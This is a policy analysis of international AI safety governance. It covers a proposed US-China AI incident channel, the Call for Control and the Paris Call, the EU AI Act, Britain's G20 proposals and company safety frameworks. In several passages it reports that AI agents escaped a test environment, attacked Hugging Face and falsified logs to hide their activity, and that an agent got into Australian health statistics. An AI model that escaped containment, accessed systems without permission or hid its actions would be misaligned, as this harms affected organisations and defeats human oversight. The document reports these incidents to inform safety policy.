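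The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow what they were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake a rescue for an attack. An AI incident channel would serve a similar purpose. A power company whose network is under attack cannot easily tell whether the attacker is a runaway AI agent or a foreign military, and its government may have to decide quickly how to respond.

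Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and had sometimes collided. In the agreement, the two navies undertook to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal dangerous manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to go over complaints. The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet, which is one reason both governments could accept it.

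The US and Chinese navies and air forces meet regularly under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to review rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times reported that they met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and chose topics for 2027. AI officials from the two countries could hold regular meetings too, since people who have discussed minor incidents for years will find it easier to talk during a serious one.

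### Which AI incidents should count?

The experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but might not fit Chan's.

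A low threshold for using the line gives officials practice and early warning but may overwhelm them with minor alerts. A high threshold avoids this, but officials might then have to use the line for the first time in an emergency. The governments could combine the two by giving each class of event its own contacts and time limit. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Event | First contact | Time limit | First message |
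|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system threatens nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure | Duty officers, who alert both leaders' offices | One hour | What is happening and whether any government ordered it |
| An AI agent enters computer systems in the other country without permission | Technical centres | One day | Which networks are at risk and how to block the agent |
| A near miss has lessons for both countries | Dialogue delegations | Next regular meeting | What went wrong and what fixed it |

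The top row follows Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who said that news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders. She also distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. According to Arab48, the risks Bessent listed before the September summit included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, so the channel should carry warnings about both accidents and attacks.

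Openly released models make it harder to decide which government should call the other. Anyone can download one and run it in a third country, possibly without the knowledge of its developer or either government. The simplest rule would make the first government to learn of a danger responsible for warning the other, wherever the model came from. This would also avoid an argument about blame during an attack.

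### Who calls, how soon and with what information?

Neither government can report an incident that a company has not disclosed, so Triolo thinks both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need technical staff for the channel, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. Each side should name one office that is open at all hours and a deputy who can act when the usual official is away.

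The time limit should start when officials first have good reason to suspect an incident. If it started only when they understood the cause, a warning could come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even their developer might have needed time to work out what had happened. In their first message, officials could say "we do not yet know" and promise an update within hours.

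The sender would have to reveal enough for the other side to protect itself, such as the addresses the agent is using and the commands that stop it, but could leave out how the developer trained the model. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A rule against publishing a warning without the sender's consent would help, as would a promise not to treat the warning itself as an admission of guilt.

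A more serious objection is that a government could use the channel to lie. It might launch a cyberattack and report it as an accident, hoping to avoid retaliation. No procedure can rule this out, but lying would be risky. Investigators could compare any technical details the government supplied with what the attacker did. If the government refused to help stop the attack, its claim would soon become less believable. The victim could also still respond however it chose.

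Testing is the last part of the design. When a line fails at a random moment, its users discover the fault after half the testing interval on average, which is 30 minutes with hourly tests but about six weeks with quarterly ones. Automatic tests show only that the equipment works, so officials should also make unannounced calls, perhaps once a month, and record how long it takes someone with authority to answer. A yearly exercise with an invented incident would show whether the warning reaches the people who need it.

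### When Beijing does not answer

In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and for hours American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. In February 2023, the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon then asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China declined.

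China has also closed military channels in protest. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended the military hotline, according to UA.News. It cancelled that year's maritime safety meetings too. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline but then made little use of it.

These problems had political causes that better equipment would not have fixed. Chinese strategists have long suspected that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, so they can see keeping a line open as a favour to Washington. A Chinese official who answers early in a crisis also risks saying something the leadership has not approved.

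An AI channel is more likely to be answered than the military hotline, at least for accidents, because China gains nothing by refusing to hear that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese hospital's computer systems. Designers can improve the odds by keeping the channel separate from the military hotline and putting technical staff in charge. They should also authorise duty officers in advance to acknowledge warnings without waiting for political approval. Because Beijing might still not reply, the first message should contain everything the other side needs to protect itself.

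The two governments could also agree in writing to keep the channel open during other disputes. The commitment would be voluntary, so either government might break it. But shutting down a line for hospital emergencies because of an argument over Taiwan would be harder to justify than canceling a meeting of admirals.

### Swapping methods for testing models

Bessent's wider aim for the dialogue is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. The exchange of testing methods he expected could help achieve this.

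Some tests are much safer to share than others. A procedure for checking whether an agent stays inside its test environment reveals little about how to build a better agent. But a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain dangerous information in its questions, and a detailed record of a model's failures could show attackers how to exploit it. Sharing tests also carries a commercial risk, because a developer can train its next model to do well on a rival's test.

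The United States and China could begin by testing the same older, openly available model. Each would use its own methods to test for the same dangers, and specialists would compare the results. If American testers found that the model attacked an outside computer in 8 per cent of trials and Chinese testers found 1 per cent, they could check whether the difference came from the instructions, the tools or the way they counted. Neither side would have to reveal anything about an unreleased product.

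This would be a modest step, and it would not show whether the newest models were safe. But a later agreement might depend on both governments interpreting a test result the same way, and they can learn to do that before they trust each other with more.

### A written rule on military decisions

Trump and Xi could state the Shenzhen understanding in one sentence and publish it in English and Chinese. They could build on the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, and the promised action plan would be a natural place for a broader one.

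Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that general wording might not be enough. The Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. Unless the rules clearly reserve certain decisions for people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. An officer who approves hundreds of targets in a few minutes is "involved" in those decisions but has little control over them.

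A useful agreement would name the decisions it covers and require that the person making them has the time, information and authority to refuse. Negotiators could start with the decision to open fire on the other country's forces and leave automatic missile defence for later.

The rule would be hard to verify because no satellite can show whether a person approved a strike, and either military could remove the human step with a software update. This would make it much weaker than a ban on something outsiders can see. It might still shape training and the design of new weapons, and it would give each government grounds to ask after a dangerous encounter, ideally through the incident channel, whether a person had ordered the action.

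### A testing duty at home

Without waiting for an agreement, either government could require its developers to test frontier models before release and report serious incidents, then invite the other to do the same. Washington could make the invitation specific by offering to share summaries of its incident reports with Beijing once China imposed a comparable requirement.

If one country restricts conduct of this kind and its rival does not, the first country need not be much worse off, because the rule would also protect its own citizens. In the Hugging Face attack, an American company's agents attacked a platform in the United States. A reporting duty would have had some value to Americans whatever China did, and it would produce reports to send through the incident channel.

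The main drawback is delay, which the Trump administration seems unwilling to accept. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Trump wrote in September, referring to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can punish a company after an attack, but they do not test its models beforehand. The voluntary accord that developers signed with the White House addresses some of the same issues but creates no legal duty.

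Congress might be more willing. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her proposal goes well beyond a testing duty, and most legislators may not support it, but it could make a simple requirement to test and report look like a compromise.

China could move first more easily than the United States. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for generative AI services that can influence public opinion, although these mostly cover the content the services produce. It could add tests for hacking and for agents that escape human control. Foreigners might doubt that Chinese officials enforced the rule, but Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so laboratories abroad could download them and repeat the tests.

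### Why each side holds back

The US government fears losing its lead in AI, and Trump has made clear he does not want to share it with China. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both governments wary of anything that might slow them down. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

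China objects most to American chip controls. Looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Instead, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule extends to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

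China also has leverage through its exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that electronics makers and other industries need. It had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. The wider trade truce runs out on 10 January. Either expiry could turn the argument over chips into a larger dispute.

The controls also make Chinese officials suspicious of safety proposals. Roytburg reported that at the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation, warned governments not to use safety as a reason to withhold technology. An American who proposes a limit on large training runs will immediately face that objection, because the United States already limits China's access to the necessary chips.

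### Can chip controls and safety talks continue together?

The two governments have so far kept talking despite the new rule. Trump and Xi met three days after it and promised more cooperation on AI, and their militaries held the maritime talks in the same week. Fudan University, in Shanghai, similarly noted in May that rivalry over chips and frontier models had not eased but that both governments still thought it worth talking. A few weeks of cordial contact prove little, though. China might still retaliate, and The Straits Times' report on Shenzhen cites Chinese and foreign analysts who expect the technology dispute to continue.

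A dispute over chips need not stop the United States and China from warning each other about AI incidents or sharing testing methods, since these steps don't require either country to have fewer chips. Chip controls would, however, make a limit on AI capability harder to check. Inspectors would need to know how much computing power each country has and how it is used, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide both.

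Supporters of the controls have a serious argument that a large lead would let a country slow down, while a country only a few weeks ahead may feel that it cannot. But Beijing has no guarantee that Washington would use a larger lead to slow down, and Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead. In Asia Times, Chinese commentators predicted more curbs and said these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls will also lose some of their value as a bargaining tool.

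To trade chips for safety commitments, the United States would have to offer chips that China wants. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few of them. He has an interest in presenting this as a sign that the controls work, but if he is right about the orders, China would concede little in return for more H200 licences. Better chips would be more attractive, but the United States could not take them back if China later broke its commitments.

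Rented computing power would be easier to trade, because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes. For example, the Commerce Department could license a Chinese safety institute to rent advanced chips for testing, on condition that the provider monitors how the institute uses them. The exchange would be small and reversible, as Osgood recommended. But the rule of 16 November restricts this kind of access, so Washington would first have to make an exception to its newest policy.

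### What Trump and Xi could do in Miami

The G20 summit on 14 and 15 December gives Trump and Xi another chance to talk. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the Americans had thinned out the official agenda and that sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. In September both governments wrote that Trump and Xi intended to attend each other's summits.

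The two leaders can agree on a text of their own without the other members, so the hosts' dislike of global AI rules is less of an obstacle than it seems. The Shenzhen sentence would be a good candidate for that text, provided both governments publish it in the same words. They could also name the offices at each end of the incident channel and set a date for the first test call. None of this would require the United States to sell any chips or China to drop its objection to the controls.

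The United States and China have good reason to act soon. Their trade truce expires less than four weeks after the summit, and a new US Congress takes office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in that Congress to press for stricter chip controls, and says Beijing already senses "a storm coming".

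## First moves open to coalitions of other states

Other governments cannot settle the dispute between Washington and Beijing over chips, but they can act while it continues. Although most have no frontier developer to restrain, they have things that developers need, and they have more influence when several of them use these together.

### What these states can offer or withhold

A developer that wants to sell a model in a country must follow that country's laws, wherever it trained the model. The influence those laws have on the developer depends on the size of the market. Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit worldwide, and complying with a new testing law would cost it $300 million a year. If a single country with that law supplies 1 per cent of the profit, or $100 million, the developer will leave. If a coalition with the same law supplies 20 per cent, or $2 billion,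 it will stay and do the tests. If each member demanded different tests, the cost would rise, and more developers would leave.

Some governments also know how to test models. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain can offer its testing expertise to governments that would otherwise have to rely on a developer's own account of what its model can do.

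Data centres need land, electricity and planning permission. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that after public opposition to new data centres in Canada, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a voluntary agreement with leading companies to limit noise and pollution and to work with communities on water and power. A government could also make incident reporting a condition of planning permission. Developers might then build in a less demanding country, so the condition would work best if other governments competing for data centres adopted it too.

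A few countries are essential to making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of the best processors and memory. A threat to cut off supplies would hurt these countries' own industries and invite retaliation. Their sales records might be more useful, because inspectors could use them to estimate how much computing power a country or company has.

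Finally, every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly. The 32 states that Gill counted behind the Call for Control in November make up 17 per cent of its members. They would need 65 more to reach a majority of the whole Assembly.

### The Call for Control

In the official text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, Stubb, Støre and the other leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to explore the new institution described earlier.

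The leaders promised very little themselves. A company can choose to test its own models, but only a legislature can require its competitors to do so, and no signatory promised to pass such a law. Because signing required so little of governments, a signature is weak evidence that a government will do anything difficult. The modest requirements probably also helped bring together governments as different as those of Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

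Reports differ on how many countries signed at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission. The official list covers 20, because two of the leaders on it represent Finland. France is not on the list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned its absence in the headline. Of the 20 countries, 11 are European, not counting Türkiye, and none is in Latin America. Only five of the G20's nineteen member countries signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

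European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's signature may be the most useful, because the Commission enforces the only law in the group that already covers frontier models across a large market.

### The Paris Call

About fifty people attended Macron's meeting on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as founding signatories. All of these governments except France had already signed the Call for Control.

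| Government | Call for Control at launch | Paris Call at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| France | Did not sign | Signed |
| Germany, Australia and 13 others | Signed | Did not sign |
| Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | Did not sign | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |
| United States | Did not sign | Bessent took part, but the US did not sign |
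| China, India | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Global News names Japan as an early supporter, but Japan does not appear on the official list. By 23 November, Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government. If that is right, the Paris Call grew quickly. Those 18 leaders may represent fewer than 18 countries, however, since Finland had two signatures on the earlier text.

The main difference from the Call for Control is that companies also signed the declaration. They were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency presented the declaration as the first to combine company commitments of this kind. That overstates its novelty, since the text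 itself cites promises that companies made at Seoul in 2024.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework will focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Buyers could then compare models without relying on the sellers' descriptions.

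The governments promised to improve early alerts and reports of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on warnings. They also plan confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels matter because an employee may be the first person outside management to know about an attack that a company has kept quiet.

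On responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. That last promise comes closest to what Mottley asked for in Bridgetown, but the signatories have so far promised only to clarify the law.

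### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) thinks so, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. A developer can therefore test a model, find it dangerous, publish a summary and release it anyway without breaking a common rule.

CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had already asked for such limits. He said in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) that if nations could not agree on what to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do." He was announcing the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign that called for governments to reach that agreement by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call contains such an agreement.

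Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that without regulators to follow it up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's communiqué.

Supporters can reply that verification can come later, since the signatories have already accepted independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. The record of earlier treaties is mixed. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban, which had no verification. Governments did agree to limit CFCs two years after the Vienna Convention, but they had kept negotiating, and the Paris signatories have no comparable negotiation under way. They could start one by naming a date, such as the AI summit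 in Switzerland in June 2027, by which each company must show which outsiders tested its models and what access they had.

They also need to settle a small difference between two official copies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas where participants agreed that immediate results are urgent. The same sentence in the Canadian copy ends with risk management and omits the word. The difference may be a drafting slip, but CeSIA's criticism concerns this point.

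### How a declaration becomes a test

The Paris signatories gave a role in the evaluation work to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and links the public bodies that study and test advanced models. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

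The network could develop a test for the promised shutdown mechanisms. Institutes in two countries would give the same agent a long task, order it to stop halfway through and count how often it stopped. If one institute recorded 99 stops in 100 trials and the other 90, they would compare their instructions and tools until they could explain the difference. Without an agreed method, a developer could quote whichever result looked better. Once the institutes agreed on a method, they could publish it, and a regulator or public buyer could require a minimum score.

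The Japanese Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, favours cooperation of this kind. After the Paris meeting, she called for more exchanges on risk assessment and said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, Libnanews reported. Countries can measure a danger in the same way and still pass different laws about it. Cooperation on measurement may therefore also suit the United States, whose officials can take part without accepting what their government calls global governance.

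Canada and Britain also have a bilateral partnership on AI security, which they renewed on 13 October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Two governments that trust each other may be willing to share confidential results that they would not share among ten. But countries without a testing institute, which need the results most, are unlikely to be invited.

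Institutes also depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Unless a law requires companies to give that access, testers see only what a company chooses to show them, and a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating. The network can make testing more reliable, but governments have to require access by law.

### Britain's plan for the G20

The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took office in July and began presenting Britain as an honest broker in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The idea has support in British policy circles. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published after the 2025 summit by RUSI, a defence research institute in London, argued that other states could help build consensus between the major powers and that a narrower focus on security might prove more practical. Britain signed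 neither of the autumn's calls at launch. This may help Burnham with Washington, which dislikes such texts, but it also means he will be asking others to accept duties his own government has not yet accepted.

On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

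- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham published a letter from the AI Security Institute to support his case. The institute says it is "highly uncertain" but believes that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter carries some weight because the institute tests models from several companies and sells none, although it is part of a government that wants an agreement.

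Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait that long, so he has asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit in mid-December. He has also offered its expertise to other countries. The standards could become a focal point if they appear before competing drafts. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney welcomed the initiative in a Facebook post on 1 December and said Canada was ready to work with Britain and its G20 partners.

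Burnham has also funded the plan. The latest British budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. His office did not say how much will go to testing. Other governments can still take the spending more seriously than a speech, because money spent cannot be recovered.

Burnham's position is weakest at home. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is understandable, because a British law alone might send investment elsewhere. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its parent company did not sign the Paris Call. A British duty to report incidents would immediately cover part of a leading developer and give Burnham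 a domestic measure to show other leaders in Manchester.

The G20's one advantage over both calls is that the United States and China are members. But by custom it works by consensus, so either country can keep a duty out of the text. Trump and Xi might accept a sentence about human control, as Bessent says they did for military decisions. The second and third guardrails, on incident reports and independent checks, will be harder to agree on.

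### Market access and the EU AI Act

France cannot easily carry out Macron's proposal to make market entry depend on the principles of the Paris Call, because the EU's single market has common rules for AI models. Macron would have to persuade the Commission and other governments. The Élysée's list of participants at the November meeting included no official EU representative, and only three of the EU's 27 members signed the Paris Call at launch.

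Another weakness of his proposal is that a company can accept principles quickly, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have. The condition would put pressure on Google, Meta and xAI to sign, but it would not show that any of the six had tested a model properly. Governments would learn more if they made entry depend on a completed evaluation.

Macron wants something similar for children. Before the Paris Peace Forum in November, he said that companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before children use their models, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He also promised to push for a European regulation and to urge the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. Child protection is a sensible place to start because few politicians will argue against it. Once evaluators exist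 to certify models for children, governments could ask them to look for other dangers, though judging whether a model helps with biological weapons requires different expertise from judging its effects on children's mental health.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including companies based in California or Hangzhou.

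The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, ask a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The enforcement record is therefore only four months long. Spielkamp was already complaining in September that European authorities should use the laws they had. Investigations of large companies usually take much longer than four months, so it is too early to say that the Commission will not act. But a threat to restrict access works only if companies believe it, and they will learn more from the Commission's first serious case than from another declaration. Macron's November promise of a future European regulation might suggest to them that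 the present one matters little.

Market access as a source of leverage has limits that no regulator can remove. A developer can decide that a market is not worth the trouble, and the government then has to explain to its own businesses why competitors abroad have better tools. The US government may also treat a restriction on American models as a trade barrier and retaliate. More fundamentally, market access gives governments leverage only over models that companies want to sell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment, and a threat to block a product would do little to make a company secure a model that it uses only internally.

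### Start with the willing or with the two leading powers?

Governments that already agree can move quickly and write a more demanding text. Finland and Norway, for example, did not have to negotiate with the United States over the words "independent evaluation". Willing governments can also try out arrangements that others may copy later. If six countries run a repository of test results for a year, a seventh can see what it costs and whether companies cooperate.

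The United States and China have authority over the companies whose conduct matters most. An agreement between them could change how those companies work, even if no other government signed it. But the two tend to agree on narrow subjects and can exclude other countries from the benefits. For example, their incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing. Australia needed a warning as much as the United States or China would have when an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics.

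The main danger for a coalition is mistaking its own growth for progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed or caused the best-known incidents of 2026, and none of the six founding states of the Paris Call has authority over these companies in their home country. Ten more signatures from similar states would not give the coalition that authority.

A coalition can also make the leading powers less willing to join. If the US government sees a text as a European attempt to control American companies, it may refuse measures it would have accepted from a neutral group of scientists. China, which has its own AI organisation and partnerships, could offer developing countries a rival text. The coalition might then weaken its own text to attract the two powers, and they might still not join.

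Coalitions can partly get around this problem by signing up companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the US government did not, so its commitments apply to some American companies without their government's consent. If these companies keep their promises, they will bear costs that Google and Meta avoid, and they may start to want rules that cover everyone, as DuPont did with CFCs. But a company could also quietly do less than it promised, so the coalition needs outsiders who can check.

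A limit on AI capability has to start with the United States and China, but other willing states can begin with common test methods and incident reports. They should let American and Chinese specialists take part without signing anything, as Bessent did when he joined the Paris discussion.

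## First moves open to AI companies

AI companies control even the models they never sell, which governments cannot influence by denying access to their markets. But the more a step costs a company, the more it will want to know what its rivals will do.

### Five moves, from cheap to expensive

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest first move. In it, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do if a model has them. An insincere company could easily write one too, so rivals learn little about the developer's intentions, but they can copy the text. Governments can hold the company to it and could use it as a draft for legislation.

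Letting in outside evaluators is riskier for a company, because they may leak trade secrets or publish something embarrassing. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it had them examine GPT-5 for deception and hacking ability, among other things. Such tests show what a model can do, but an evaluator embedded in the company can also see how it trains and uses the model. If the company lets the evaluator publish, rivals and governments can learn whether it is keeping its promises.

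A company that discloses an incident risks lawsuits and lost customers, but other developers learn what to guard against, and governments learn of dangers they could not have seen themselves. Disclosure is the strongest evidence of a company's intentions when nobody else would have discovered the incident.

Delaying a release costs even more, but outsiders may not be able to tell why a company waited. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent part of those seven months on safety work, but it was also preparing a product, so a rival could not have known how much of the delay was restraint.

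Pausing training is usually the most expensive step, because it delays later models while the company keeps paying for staff and chips. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Rivals could conclude that OpenAI was worried enough to lose time, though some might have seen only a chance to catch up.

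A company that pauses must also decide when to resume. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI's controlling nonprofit must answer for how quickly the company resumed, among other decisions. State attorneys general obtained commitments on such decisions when OpenAI restructured, so public officials have grounds to ask about them.

### From one company's policy to state law

In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first of its kind. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. If tests showed that a model was too dangerous for the existing safeguards, Anthropic would not release it until better ones were ready, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell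 behind.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined afterwards. Each company promised to decide which risks would be intolerable and to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits it had set.

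Lawmakers then drew on the frameworks. The European Union's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 asks developers of the most capable models to write a framework and keep to it. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

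Meanwhile, Anthropic was loosening its safety policy. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level, including detailed tests for warning signs, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections but without those tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

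A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, less than two and a half years after making it. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Other companies took comparable steps after Anthropic, but that sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic created the momentum. OpenAI and Google might have written policies anyway, because the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had helped develop the idea of a scaling policy. Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the form of the later documents, which converged on its approach of setting levels of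 dangerous ability and attaching safeguards to them.

The chain is better evidence about how commitments get reversed. Legislatures had adopted the duty to have a framework, so it survived, but the promise to stop depended on one company's continued willingness. Even California's law allows a developer to rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for that law and kept its scaling policy alongside it. A company with two documents can put its legal duties in one and drop an ambition from the other without breaking the law.

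Anthropic's new condition and the case for chip controls both rest on the idea that only a clear leader can risk slowing down. Anthropic may be describing its position honestly, but a rival that had relied on its old pledge to stop would have been mistaken. The new policy put more weight on regular risk reports, which METR has reviewed, so outsiders gained information even though they lost the pledge.

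### How well do companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to President Biden's administration from 2023. It used a detailed rubric to assess what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent.

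The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

Wang and colleagues' study measures how far an outsider could confirm that companies were keeping their commitments. For weight security, in most cases an outsider could not confirm this at all. A company that scored zero may still have had good security and kept the details private, which is sometimes sensible. A high score can also mislead, since a company can describe a practice well and carry it out badly.

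*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published since Seoul, out of the 20 that signatories had promised. It scored each framework against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52 per cent.

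The scores are low partly because the criteria require more than the Seoul text did, so a framework could meet every promise from Seoul and still score poorly. The study also rates only documents, so it doesn't show whether companies follow them. Its most useful finding here is that most companies had not specified the capability level at which they would pause development, although they had promised in Seoul to stop if they could not control a risk.

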